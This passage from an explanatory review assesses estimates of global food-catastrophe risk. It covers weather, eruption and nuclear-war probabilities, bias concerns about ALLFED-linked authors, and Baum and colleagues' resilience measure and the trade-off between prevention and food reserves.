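Sceptics are largely right that today's record stocks would protect the world against a one-year weather loss of 5 to 8 percent, but stocks offer much less protection against a loss of 40 percent that lasts for years.

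The back-test is evidence against the highest published figures, but it cannot rule out events that happen once in several centuries. It therefore only partly supports sceptics who say that a disaster that hasn't occurred in six decades is not worth much worry.

Criticism of the authors' interests is more justified. Denkenberger is an author of five of the six earlier comparisons described here (all but the expert survey), so their agreement is not independent confirmation. He and several of the other authors work with ALLFED, which exists to promote preparation for food disasters. The 2022 paper discloses its authors' links to research on resilient foods (foods that need little sunlight) and uses a survey that ALLFED ran. It concludes that spending on such foods is probably more cost-effective than spending on AI safety. Its response to the concern about bias is that two of its four authors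 have also published on AI safety.

An estimator's interest in the answer is a reason to check the inputs, and here some look too low and others too high. The 0.1 percent for eruptions is lower than the 0.16 percent from the ice cores. The 0.2 percent for nuclear war is two to four times what forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, although those forecasts covered only very deadly wars. The 1 percent for a 10 percent weather loss is at least twice what the taskforce's models support, and this error matters most because weather makes up most of the total. Correcting it would lower the 2016 sum from 1.4 to about 0.9 percent a year, which is still a serious risk.

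### Preventing disasters or preparing for them

The most dangerous scenario is not always the best one to spend money on, because some causes are easier to prevent than others. Governments can reduce the risk of nuclear war and can look for asteroids, but nobody can stop an eruption. Baum and colleagues therefore consider resilience, the ability to keep people fed after a disaster whatever caused it. They measure it as

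*R* = (stored food + farm output + food made without sunlight) / (population × food each person needs),

where a value of 1 or more means that there is enough for everyone.

Baum and colleagues reason that because so many known global catastrophes would damage the food supply, unknown ones probably would too. Resilience is therefore valuable against threats that nobody has thought of. The table of scenarios has no row for these threats, so its total is probably too low.

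They still argue against making *R* as large as possible. Food reserves could absorb almost unlimited money that might do more good elsewhere, including in preventing disasters, and building them up quickly would take food from people who are hungry now. They recommend a mix of prevention and preparation but do not calculate the proportions.

The nine scenarios together have an expected loss of about 193 days of food per century, so a programme that replaced a tenth of the food lost in any disaster would save roughly 19 days. Reducing the chance of full-scale nuclear war by a tenth would save roughly 13 days, and reducing it by a fifth would save 26. Either reduction would also prevent deaths from the explosions. The better choice depends on what each programme costs and how likely it is to work, and there is very little evidence on how much any policy reduces the chance of war.

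The food reserves needed to prepare for a catastrophe depend heavily on whether other sources can replace lost production. In the hypothetical disaster that Baum and colleagues describe, relying on reserves alone would take six years' supply, about twelve times what the world held when they wrote. If factories could make food from wood or natural gas and increase production within two years, just over one year's supply would be enough. They stress that this is only an illustration, since nobody has yet produced such foods on that scale.
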